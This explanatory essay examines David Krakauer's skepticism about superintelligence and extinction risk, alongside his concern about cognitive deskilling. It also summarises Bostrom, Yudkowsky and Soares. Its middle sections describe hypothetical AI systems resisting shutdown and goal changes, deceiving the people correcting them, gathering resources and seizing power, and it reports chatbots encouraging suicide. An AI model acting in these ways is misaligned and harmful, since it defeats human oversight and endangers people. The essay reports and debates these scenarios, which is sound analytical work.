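# David Krakauer's criticism of existential AI-risk and superintelligence narratives

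## Who David Krakauer is and the AI scenarios he criticizes

David Krakauer is an evolutionary theorist and the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico that studies complex systems. Since 2015 he has argued in interviews and essays that warnings about a hostile, superhuman AI draw attention away from the more immediate problem of people handing over skills and judgement to machines. His view of AI comes from research on how intelligence evolved, and he uses the word "intelligence" in a narrower sense than most people who write about superintelligence.

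Krakauer objects to the scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence goes rogue and humanity does not survive. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. A rogue AI acts on its own aims against the wishes of the people responsible for it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

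### From evolutionary theory to complex systems

Krakauer was professor of mathematical genetics at the University of Wisconsin, Madison, and became president of the Santa Fe Institute in 2015, according to his biography on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (2023). He has a doctorate in evolutionary theory from Oxford. In Waking Up's *Complexity & Stupidity* (2016), he told the writer Sam Harris that he studies the evolution of intelligence and stupidity on Earth. His research examines how living things and human technologies store and process information. He uses "information" in the engineer Claude Shannon's technical sense, a reduction of uncertainty, and explains it with the example of driving across a city. A driver who turns at random may eventually arrive, but one with a map arrives quickly, and the time saved is a measure of the information in the map.

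A group that included Nobel laureates founded the institute in the mid-1980s. As Krakauer tells it, they wanted to do for the complex world what mathematical physics had done for the simple one. "Simple" here means describable by a short set of equations, not easy. Krakauer told the interviewer Steve Paulson in Nautilus' *Ingenious* (2015) that a few pages of formulas capture how the sun works, while theory still cannot explain the Ebola virus, which has only a few genes. Unlike the sun, brains, economies and societies learn and adapt. They consist of many parts that each adapt on their own, so no short set of equations describes them. Krakauer calls intelligence the prototype of such a system.

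The institute has no departments or tenure, and its researchers have applied the same methods to the decline of ancient settlements in the American Southwest and to a collection of 590 constitutions. This background shapes Krakauer's approach to AI. He looks for intelligence in many species, and he thinks much of human intelligence lies outside the head, in the books, number systems and folklore that each generation inherits.

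### Intelligence, ignorance and stupidity

Krakauer measures intelligence against chance, and his usual example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who turns the faces at random is ignorant, meaning they lack the data to do any better. They will still solve the cube eventually, but it has about 43 quintillion positions, so at one turn a second this would take over a trillion years, around a hundred times the age of the universe.

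In the same example, intelligence is a set of rules that guarantees a solution within a fixed number of steps. The smallest number of turns that is enough to solve the cube from any starting position is 20.

Krakauer's example of stupidity is turning one face of a Rubik's cube forever. Four quarter-turns bring the face back to where it began, so the player only ever reaches four positions. Unless one of them is the solved cube, the player will never succeed, whereas random turning is certain to succeed given unlimited time. That is why Krakauer told Harris that stupidity is "significantly worse than chance". By stupidity he means a bad rule that people follow with enthusiasm, rather than a low degree of intelligence.

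Krakauer also said in the Nautilus interview that more data brings an ignorant or merely mistaken person closer to the truth, while a stupid rule gains nothing from it and may do worse. His example was the astronomer Percival Lowell, who believed he could see irrigation canals on Mars and offered as proof that the more he looked, the more he saw. Krakauer thinks whole cultures can be stupid in this sense, and cites Western Europe, which kept Roman numerals for some 1,500 years although a far better system existed in India and later in Arabia. His claim to Harris that Europeans therefore could not multiply or divide goes too far, since they calculated on counting boards, but the numerals did make written arithmetic very clumsy.

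On these definitions, intelligence is a matter of economy. It makes hard problems easy, and athletes and birds have it as well as mathematicians. Krakauer thinks little of IQ, and compared using it to judging a Picasso by its price. A decade later, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) still emphasized economy, reserving the word "intelligence" for a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly, with few concepts and little energy.

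People who warn about superintelligence mostly define intelligence differently from Krakauer. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, described it as the ability to predict and steer the world on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification in November 2025. Under this definition, intelligence depends on the results a system achieves, regardless of how efficiently it achieves them. A machine that won every contest by brute force could count as superintelligent for Soares but barely intelligent for Krakauer. The argument that such a machine would be dangerous relies only on Soares's definition.

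### The argument for a dangerous superintelligence

Krakauer tends to describe the feared machine as a figure from film. In 2015 he spoke of machines that realize they compete with people for energy and turn people into batteries, and in conversation with Harris he named *The Matrix*. Researchers who expect a catastrophe argue instead that it could come from a system that is very good at reaching its goals, when those goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Such a system would not have to hate people or be conscious.

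The oldest part comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities. Such a machine could therefore design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), expressed the speed of the process as a ratio:

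dI/dt = D / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, D is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is its resistance to improvement. Once the system does its own design work, D grows along with I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls as the system improves, intelligence grows even faster. But if R rises in proportion to I, because the easy discoveries come first, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady rate.

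Much of the dispute over the explosion is about R. Skeptics point out that AI research needs experiments, chips and electricity as well as thought, and that cleverer designers cannot speed all of these up equally. Others reject I. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the commentator Mike Brock (2026) argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. This is a fair objection to the formula but a weaker one to the wider argument. Soares defines superintelligence as "better than every human at every mental task", which is a task-by-task comparison and needs no single scale. The wider argument doesn't need an explosion either, because a slow climb to the same level would mainly give people more time to notice mistakes.

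Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Being good at achieving goals does not determine which goals a system has, so a brilliant system could in principle devote itself to making paperclips. Some moral philosophers disagree, arguing that a superintelligence might come to behave well if there are moral truths and grasping them is enough to motivate a rational mind. Other critics accept the thesis but think it proves little, since it concerns what is possible and developers do not pick goals at random. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) treats the paperclip story as a guide to human intuitions and fears more than to AI. Bostrom offered the story as an illustration, though, and the thesis serves only to rule out the inference that a system will be benevolent because it is very intelligent.

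His other claim, called instrumental convergence, builds on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It holds that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. A machine that is switched off can neither make paperclips nor cure diseases, so even without a survival instinct, a capable planner has a reason to avoid shutdown, to stop people from changing its goal, and to gather money, computing power and raw materials. The claim is strongest for systems that plan far ahead toward an open-ended aim. A program with a small, bounded job, such as translating one page, gains nothing from acquiring more resources, and critics doubt that AI systems will become such relentless planners. Proponents answer that companies want systems that can carry out long projects on their own, because those are the most valuable.

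This concern depends on developers being unable to simply choose an AI's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that with present methods they cannot. Soares explained on The Great Simplification that engineers set up something like a trillion adjustable numbers rather than writing a modern AI line by line. An automated process then repeatedly adjusts each number, for as long as a year, in whatever direction improves performance on the training task. This process selects for performance, but nobody specifies the internal drives that produce it.

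Soares's evidence from current systems includes chatbots that have encouraged teenagers toward suicide in long conversations, even though the same chatbots say this is wrong when asked directly. A system can evidently represent the intended rule and still not follow it. Soares also points out that humans reached the Moon although natural selection never favored skill in rocketry. Yudkowsky has long made a related point about goals, that natural selection favored reproduction but produced humans who invented contraception.

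Alignment researchers disagree about this step. The more hopeful ones reply that developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, find the fault and retrain it. They attribute the chatbot cases to bad training and think better training can fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that correction works only while the system is too weak to resist or deceive the people correcting it, so success with weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Soares also thinks that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will probably not reach superintelligence on their own. If he is right, the behavior of current models, good or bad, is only indirect evidence for either side.

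The last step leads from unintended goals to extinction. Soares says that most objectives are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people can survive only within a narrow range of conditions. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who have nothing against ants but put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be. Newport finds sloppy thinking and hyperbole in Yudkowsky's case. A more specific doubt is whether superior thinking would turn into physical power quickly enough, since people run the power plants and factories that any AI depends on. Soares expects machines that think thousands of times faster than people, copy themselves and build their own infrastructure.

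These disputes matter more for some conclusions than for others. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the most likely outcome of building superintelligence is the death of literally everybody, and that claim requires every step to be probable. A case for caution requires much less. Soares compares the situation to an airliner that has no landing gear and whose engineers think they have an 80 percent chance of building it in flight. Few people would board such a plane. A critic who wants to dismiss the scenario also has to answer this weaker case for caution.

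### Krakauer's main statements, by date

- April 2015: in the Nautilus interview he calls machine domination too remote to be interesting and worries about apps that make people's choices for them.
- 2016 (transcript dated 13 November): on Harris's podcast, Waking Up, he separates tools that build human abilities from tools that replace them.
- 5 September 2016: in his essay for the same magazine, Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), he asks what kind of artificial intelligence people wish to become.
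- 18 July 2023: on The Jim Rutt Show he asks regulators to learn from the history of earlier technologies.
- June 2025, revised in September: with John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell he disputes that large language models have shown emergent intelligence.
- 23 September 2025: in The Generalist's *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) he presents language models, in the podcast's summary, as a more immediate threat than existential risk.
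- 19 November 2026: in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026) he and Christopher Kempes argue that scientists would still have work to do if machines outdid them.

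## Why he thinks extinction and superintelligence narratives mislead

Krakauer distrusts warnings about a dangerous superintelligence because he thinks the danger is far off, current machines are capable without being intelligent, and the people who spread the alarm may be anxious or have something to sell. He does not argue that such a superintelligence is impossible. The evidence on all these points has changed a good deal since he first spoke about them.

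### How far away the danger is

In the 2015 Nautilus interview, Steve Paulson asked Krakauer whether he worried that super smart machines would come to dominate humans. Krakauer replied that this "might be true" but was "so far away that it's not that interesting to me". He gave no date and did not explain why he thought it was distant. He thought it was more pressing that apps were already choosing people's books, films and restaurants.

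An argument of this kind depends on how far off superhuman AI is, and several forecasters now think it is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

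Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They then extrapolated several trends. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while a simple extrapolation from workers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

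These dates are uncertain. The forecasters published in a hurry and warn that their modeling may contain errors. They rely heavily on an estimate for a single company, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The forecasts also change a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months.

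Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether an intelligence explosion could run for long on better software alone, without more chips or real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to be confident in it, and puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at around 20 percent. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, falls between them. He gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

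These forecasts undercut the claim that the subject is too remote to be interesting. Even Erdil's date is only fourteen years away, and he and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a plan. But none of these is a forecast of extinction. Kokotajlo told Patel that he does not think everyone will probably be dead in a couple of years. He expects people to lose control to misaligned systems unless the companies slow down substantially, though whether that would happen is a separate dispute.

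A year after the interview, Krakauer made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. In a passage of his 2016 essay that the Santa Fe Institute quotes, he wrote that the deep question facing humanity is how people will reckon with "our hybrid nature", meaning their reliance on tools to think, rather than how they will keep a superintelligence from harming them. People could face the first question whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or never, but that doesn't make it the more important one. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion within a few years even Erdil's 20 percent probability would need a further argument for ranking the question of preventing harm second.

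### Capability without intelligence

Krakauer's second argument builds on his view that intelligence means doing "more with less", as a mathematician does by explaining more and more with a modest stock of ideas. Under the inverse square law in physics, for example, a force or intensity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, and by analogy the same idea covers gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator also contains many efficient methods, but it cannot recognize a similarity between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues therefore call it capable but not intelligent, and they think large language models may be capable in the same way on a much larger scale.

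He had made the case more bluntly on The Jim Rutt Show in 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was worse at elementary arithmetic than a 1970s Hewlett-Packard pocket calculator with about a kilobyte of stored program. Models also need vastly more words than a child hears before learning to talk. Krakauer thinks scarcity drives science forward. Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's observations to a few laws, and Newton reduced those to a simpler one. Krakauer said that if Brahe had owned a powerful computer, he would never have hired Kepler.

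In the same conversation he compared language models to libraries, crediting the comparison to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. He said libraries hold established knowledge, which makes them the background to a discovery and "not discovery engines". People make discoveries by leaving the herd, he argued, whereas a model trained on what everybody has written is "the ultimate herd". The host, Jim Rutt, rejected the metaphor, saying that models in 2023 made up facts too often to be good libraries and were more useful as quick analysts that could combine ideas in new ways. Rutt agreed that they would not do what Einstein did.

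AI has since produced results that were not in any library. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A system that helps prove it is contributing to discovery, whatever the source of its training text.

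Part of Krakauer's claim still holds, since people posed the problem and a human mathematician shared in the work. On Rutt's show, Krakauer also distinguished better prediction from "true scientific revolutions", in which someone finds a new and simpler way to see a whole subject. A proof of an old conjecture need not be a revolution of that kind. But few human mathematicians ever produce one either, so failing to do so is not a good reason to call a system a library.

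The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6 percent. The first version looks like the brute force Krakauer has in mind, and the reduction looks like a large step toward doing "more with less". This is not conclusive, because the length of a formal proof is a poor guide to the number of ideas in it, and 76,000 lines is still very long. But the reduction makes it hard to maintain that these systems can only use brute force.

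#### When a new ability counts as emergent

In the 2025 paper, Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter test for emergence, based on what happens inside a model. AI researchers often call an ability "emergent" when it appears suddenly as models grow. In one example from the paper, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1 percent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Some of these jumps become gradual improvements when researchers use a measure that gives partial credit.

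Krakauer and his co-authors say a jump in test scores is not enough, however surprising. In physics, emergence means that a simpler description becomes possible. An engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without tracking a single molecule. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explain and predict its behavior without reference to the billions of individual parameters. The paper lists five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

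- a new internal organization that appears as the system grows;
- an abrupt change of state, like water freezing;
- compressed internal representations that the system actually uses;
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- skills learned on one task that carry over to different ones.

One of their test cases is a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal picture of the board without being given one. This looks like compression, but a later study described the picture as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate shortcuts, and the evidence that the model used it to choose legal moves was weak. Krakauer and his coauthors conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is suggestive but incomplete, and that emergent intelligence in these models is unproven.

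This is a sensible standard for a scientific term. It also makes Krakauer's claim mostly about how a model reaches its answers, and a proof is equally valid however the model found it. The Riemann result therefore does not refute the paper. To refute it, someone would have to look inside the model and find the compact variables.

#### Whether an unintelligent system could be dangerous

A system that relies on brute force could still be dangerous, since the case for danger depends only on results. Krakauer and colleagues concede that AI models will probably exceed humans in many capabilities, as calculators already do in arithmetic. They add that a brute-force method can always do the job of an elegant one. If so, it can also do harmful jobs. A system that finds weaknesses in a power grid by trying a billion possibilities is no safer than one that finds them by insight.

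Other skeptics about extinction make a similar point. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI is more likely to cause mass death when it is flawed and not very intelligent. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off its bombs whenever certain fixed conditions occur. They think a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, partly because AI needs people to supply its power and chips, but their argument does not depend on AI being stupid.

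Krakauer's definition could still matter indirectly to the risk. A system that works by accumulating special cases might fail when people respond in a way it has never encountered, and one that needs enormous amounts of power is easier to find and switch off. It is unclear how far current models have the first weakness. The 2025 paper itself mentions a language model that could predict how unfamiliar mathematical systems would develop over time, without further training for the task.

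### Anxiety, marketing and distraction

Near the end of his conversation with Rutt, Krakauer raised existential risk and called the discussion of it "completely undisciplined". He asked whether Rutt accepted the "slightly neurotic narrative" or thought it "a weird form of marketing ploy". The last two phrases describe the state of mind or the motives behind the warnings, not the arguments for them.

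On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt answered that he thought mental illness played a part in some cases, and that much of the overheated talk about the AI of 2023 was essentially marketing, meant to win resources for research on longer-term dangers rather than to sell chatbots. He took those dangers seriously, including the paperclip scenario, though he did not think they were imminent, and he was glad that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were working on them. Krakauer then turned to regulation and complained that the debate ignored the history of earlier technologies.

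A person's motive for making a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Motives are relevant when there is little to go on except someone's word, as when a company describes the power of an unreleased model. They matter much less for an argument that anyone can check, such as the claim that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Skeptics can have motives too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes among the skeptics Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, which builds AI and would presumably prefer the public not to fear it.

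A more serious charge is that talk of extinction, even when sincere, does harm by drawing attention away from present problems. Melanie Mitchell, Krakauer's co-author on the emergence paper, told El País in 2024 that it takes the focus off "things that are really important right now". Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that extinction talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns companies and politicians toward future risks, all at the expense of present ones. They find the causal links weak. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the alarm. More money could also pay for work on present harms. One of the Swoboda paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so a reader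 who judged arguments by motive would have to discount that paper too.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All participants except a control group read five headlines with short introductions, either about AI catastrophe, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

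Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

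| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

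The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. It is adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Only one rating fell, the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, and its p-value was slightly above 0.05. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

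This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and it offers no direct evidence about governments. Richards and colleagues base their version of the argument on the limited time parliaments have to pass laws, a constraint that doesn't apply to survey participants, who can rate every danger as serious. They add that rules written with superintelligence in mind can interfere with other aims. For example, restrictions on publishing a model's code may make it harder to keep AI systems open to inspection or to prevent monopolies. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulation as an open question.

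If extinction talk does crowd out other work in government, that would be a reason to divide attention better, but it would not make the danger any smaller. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them.

### What science would still be for

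Krakauer took a different approach to superintelligence in a November 2026 Nautilus article written with Christopher Kempes. They assumed for the sake of argument that machines will soon solve practical problems faster than any scientist, and asked whether scientists would have anything left to do.

Kempes and Krakauer compare such a machine to an alien visitor that already knows everything people hope to discover. Humans would first have to learn to communicate with it. Learning what it knows might then take generations, and some of its knowledge might not overlap with theirs at all. There could be more interesting work to do than before. They argue that people overlook this because they value science for its usefulness. Usefulness is a good reason to fund science but a poor description of it, because the aim of science is understanding, not doing a task as well as possible, which is the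 aim of technology.

They support this with examples of activities that outlived their usefulness, such as chess, which is more popular than ever although computers play it better. A car can cover the distance faster than Sebastian Sawe, who ran the London Marathon in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds, but the race was never a means of transport. Quartz watches, which Seiko introduced in 1969, kept far better time than mechanical ones and nearly destroyed the Swiss watch industry. The industry recovered by making increasingly ingenious mechanical watches, some with parts that only display the maker's skill.

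The examples show that people keep doing things that machines do better, but they are less convincing about science as a profession. People pay for luxury watches and turn out to watch marathons, whereas much of science depends on governments that fund it for its results. Krakauer had seen this problem in 2023, when he asked on The Jim Rutt Show whether society would tolerate a pursuit that was about understanding the world and not fundamentally about usefulness.

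Understanding may not remain a human specialty either. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) propose turning aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into objectives that a machine can compute. If that works, machines could pursue the part of science that Kempes and Krakauer distinguish from utility. People might still want to understand things for themselves, just as they still want to run, but they might not be able to. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI systems may express their findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones. That would make the generations of study that Kempes and Krakauer look forward to much harder, and perhaps fruitless in some areas.

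The alien in their comparison is also a patient one, which leaves people free to study it. Those who fear superintelligence doubt exactly that.

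## Lost skills and outsourced judgement, the dangers he puts first

Krakauer worries most about people letting ordinary apps take over tasks that used to exercise their minds, a danger that does not require superintelligence. In his 2016 essay for Nautilus, he wrote that he feared "an aggressive App" rather than HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thinks such apps leave people with fewer skills and make decisions that people ought to make for themselves.

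Krakauer said on Waking Up in 2016 that the "imminent and practical debate" is about tools that already affect people's brains, arguably for the worse. The description of his 2025 interview with The Generalist goes further and attributes to him the view that cognitive atrophy is the greatest threat from AI, but that wording is the podcast's.

### Tools that teach and tools that replace

Krakauer borrows the term "cognitive artifact" from the design researcher Donald Norman. It means a tool that helps people remember, search or calculate. The astrolabe, an astronomical instrument, helped with all three. Krakauer sorts these tools by what their users can do once the tool is gone.

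A complementary artifact leaves its user more able even without it. A beginner on the abacus pushes beads along wires, but an expert can picture the beads and move them mentally. Someone who studies a map for long enough can also put it away and still know a city that other people took centuries to survey.

A competitive artifact replaces an ability instead of building it. Anyone with a calculator can multiply 1,237 by 456 in seconds, but the display shows only the answer, so the user doesn't learn how to multiply. Satellite navigation gives drivers the next turn, so they don't need a mental picture of the city. In the Nautilus essay, Krakauer called tools that build an ability "teachers and coaches" and tools that replace one "serfs".

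The test compares what a person could do before getting the tool with what they can do after losing it. The tool is complementary if they can do more afterwards, and competitive if they can do the same or less. Krakauer is not consistent about whether he expects people to end up the same or worse. In the essay they end up "no better than when we started", but on the podcast he thought they would probably be worse, because they would have forgotten how to do long division.

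People use "deskilling" to mean both losing a skill and never learning it. An adult who forgets long division has lost a skill, while a child who always uses a calculator may never learn what a classmate learns on paper. A study that demonstrates one kind of deskilling does not demonstrate the other.

Krakauer does not want to take away people's phones, and he accepts that the car is too useful to give up, though he counts it as competitive because it leaves drivers unfit and kills many people. On Waking Up he said competitive tools should worry people who cannot depend on always having them. That is a weak objection to the calculator, which is cheap and widely available. His host on The Jim Rutt Show offered a more serious case, a solar storm that knocks out the power grid for years after people have forgotten how to do things without machines.

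### How one lost skill could cost several

Krakauer also has an argument that applies even if the machines never fail. Practice with a complementary tool builds a model of it in the brain. As people improve on the abacus, he says, the brain relies less on areas associated with language and more on visual and spatial ones. He thinks this model then helps with other tasks, so that skill on the abacus improves language and geometry, and someone who can find a path across a city is better at thinking about a path from one idea to another. If so, a driver who gives up maps for satellite navigation loses practice that supported several abilities.

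His examples on Waking Up were Albert Einstein and the architect Frank Lloyd Wright, who both played with wooden cubes as children and, he said, credited the cubes with shaping their later intuitions. This is weak evidence, because many children have played with blocks and two famous men's memories are not enough to establish what the blocks contributed.

Research on mental training mostly suggests otherwise. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short 2026 review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, distinguishes skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). Training makes people better at the task they practice, but rarely at other tasks. When training has a broader effect, it seems to help people use their mental resources more efficiently without giving them more.

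One of Krakauer's own examples illustrates the problem. To show how flexible the brain is, he told Harris about people who learned to remember up to 300 digits, when the supposed limit was around 11. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which Ericsson, Chase and Faloon published in 1980, a student trained himself to repeat about 80 digits. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could repeat about six. He had learned an excellent method for digits without improving his memory in general.

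Cash and colleagues conclude that if gaining one skill does little to improve others, losing one to AI should do little to weaken them. They think basic abilities may survive even where particular skills do not. They allow that schooling may be an important exception, because it does seem to improve basic abilities modestly, and nobody yet knows what happens to children who hand mental work to AI for years. Krakauer's argument is most plausible there, because schooling consists of long and varied practice, while most training experiments are short and narrow.

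### Letting an app decide

Krakauer's second complaint is about choice. In the 2015 Nautilus interview, he said that recommendation apps had shrunk "the lake of free will" to a pond. He imagined a Voter App that would name the right candidate for a person based on their income, town and preferences, and an Eater App that would choose their dinner based on their health records and tastes. Eventually, the area in which people use their own intelligence would shrink to almost nothing.

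By free will, Krakauer means the chance to exercise choice, which is worth nothing to someone who never uses it. He told Harris this because Harris thinks the idea of free will is incoherent, and Krakauer is not making a claim about whether it exists. In the 2016 essay he compared users of recommender systems to the Lotus Eaters in the *Odyssey*, sailors who ate a fruit so delicious that they stopped wanting to go home, and Odysseus had to drag them back to the ships. Krakauer finds recommendations sinister because people give up the choice willingly and enjoy it.

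Harris objected that choice in the old bookshops was largely a matter of luck, and that a list based on the tastes of similar readers is better than a random shelf. But he worried that recommendations confine people to what they already like. Krakauer agreed that most bookshops had been terrible and called Amazon a godsend for people in remote places. He complained that a technology that could offer unprecedented freedom instead narrows people's choices, largely for economic reasons. As an example, he said that Western men dress almost identically because manufacturers find it efficient to offer them very little variety.

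Krakauer was amazed in 2015 that no such voting app existed, but Germany's Wahl-O-Mat had compared voters' answers on policy questions with the parties' positions since 2002. Its users still have to form opinions on the policies, whereas Krakauer's imagined app would work mainly from facts about the user. He also conceded that his app would be "clearly better than what we do now", since many people vote for a hairdo or a way of speaking. If the app's choices are better, the objection must be that making the decision oneself has value, or that whoever controls the app could abuse it.

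He held to the first of these in 2023. Jim Rutt proposed AI agents that would filter everything reaching a person online and pass on only the best few items each day. Krakauer replied on The Jim Rutt Show that this would outsource human judgement, and that people could simply ignore much of the technology. He uses no social media and favors physical books, and Rutt told him he was an outlier. Those habits may suit the president of a research institute better than someone who needs social media for work or friendships.

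Krakauer has spoken directly about power only a few times, and briefly. He was clearest in an interview with the writer Ian Leslie (*FLASHPOINTS #12*, 2023), where he named loans, bail and racial profiling as places where algorithms already matter, and economic inequality as a real risk. He also warned that regulation can give established companies a near-monopoly. These cases differ from the Lotus Eaters because a defendant does not choose the algorithm that helps decide on bail, whereas a viewer can ignore a film recommendation. The loss of free choice that Krakauer describes elsewhere doesn't explain what is wrong in the bail case, and he has not developed a separate account of it.

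He says even less about when people should trust a machine. He told Leslie that language models have an enormous store of other people's experience but lack the principles to check it, whereas a person might reject an idea because it breaks a law of physics. This is a reason not to hand judgement to such a model, but his claim was about the models of mid-2023. A system that checks its own proofs line by line in formal logic does apply principles of a kind.

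### Danaher's objections

The philosopher John Danaher responded to Krakauer's essay in an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He liked the distinction but thought two categories were too few, and suggested a spectrum from tools that improve the mind to tools that replace it. He also noticed that all of Krakauer's examples of good tools work like training wheels, which a skilled cyclist can remove. A pen and notepad do not fit this pattern, because Danaher has never outgrown them and thinks much better with them than without them, yet does not feel that they do his thinking for him.

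Krakauer's removal test measures dependence, but people can depend on a tool that still requires thought. Someone who loses a notepad may be no better at thinking than before they owned one, which would make the notepad competitive, like the calculator, even though its user has to think hard.

Danaher's main objection is that a new tool changes which mental tasks people have to do. He takes this from Norman, with a to-do list as the example. Someone without a list has to search their memory, while someone with one has to write it, keep it somewhere and remember to look at it. Plato's Socrates feared that writing would ruin memory. Writing did reduce the need to memorize, but people could then spend that effort on using what others had written down. Danaher quotes the novelist R. Scott Bakker, who concluded that Krakauer cannot judge the trade-offs of AI because nobody knows which mental tasks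 it will leave to people.

Danaher did not think this settled the matter. Past tools worked out well because people found other worthwhile things to do with their minds, but a technology that beats humans at every mental task might leave them no such alternatives. He compared people to flightless birds on an island that no predator has reached yet. He also thought narrower objections were stronger than Krakauer's general one. For example, some activities matter because a person does them, so a loving message loses its point if an app writes it.

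This last idea gives Krakauer's argument about judgement the support it lacks. Voting may be an activity of that kind, though the case is harder to make for picking a restaurant. If voting is, an app that chose better than the citizen would still not make up for the citizen's absence.

### Chess and Go

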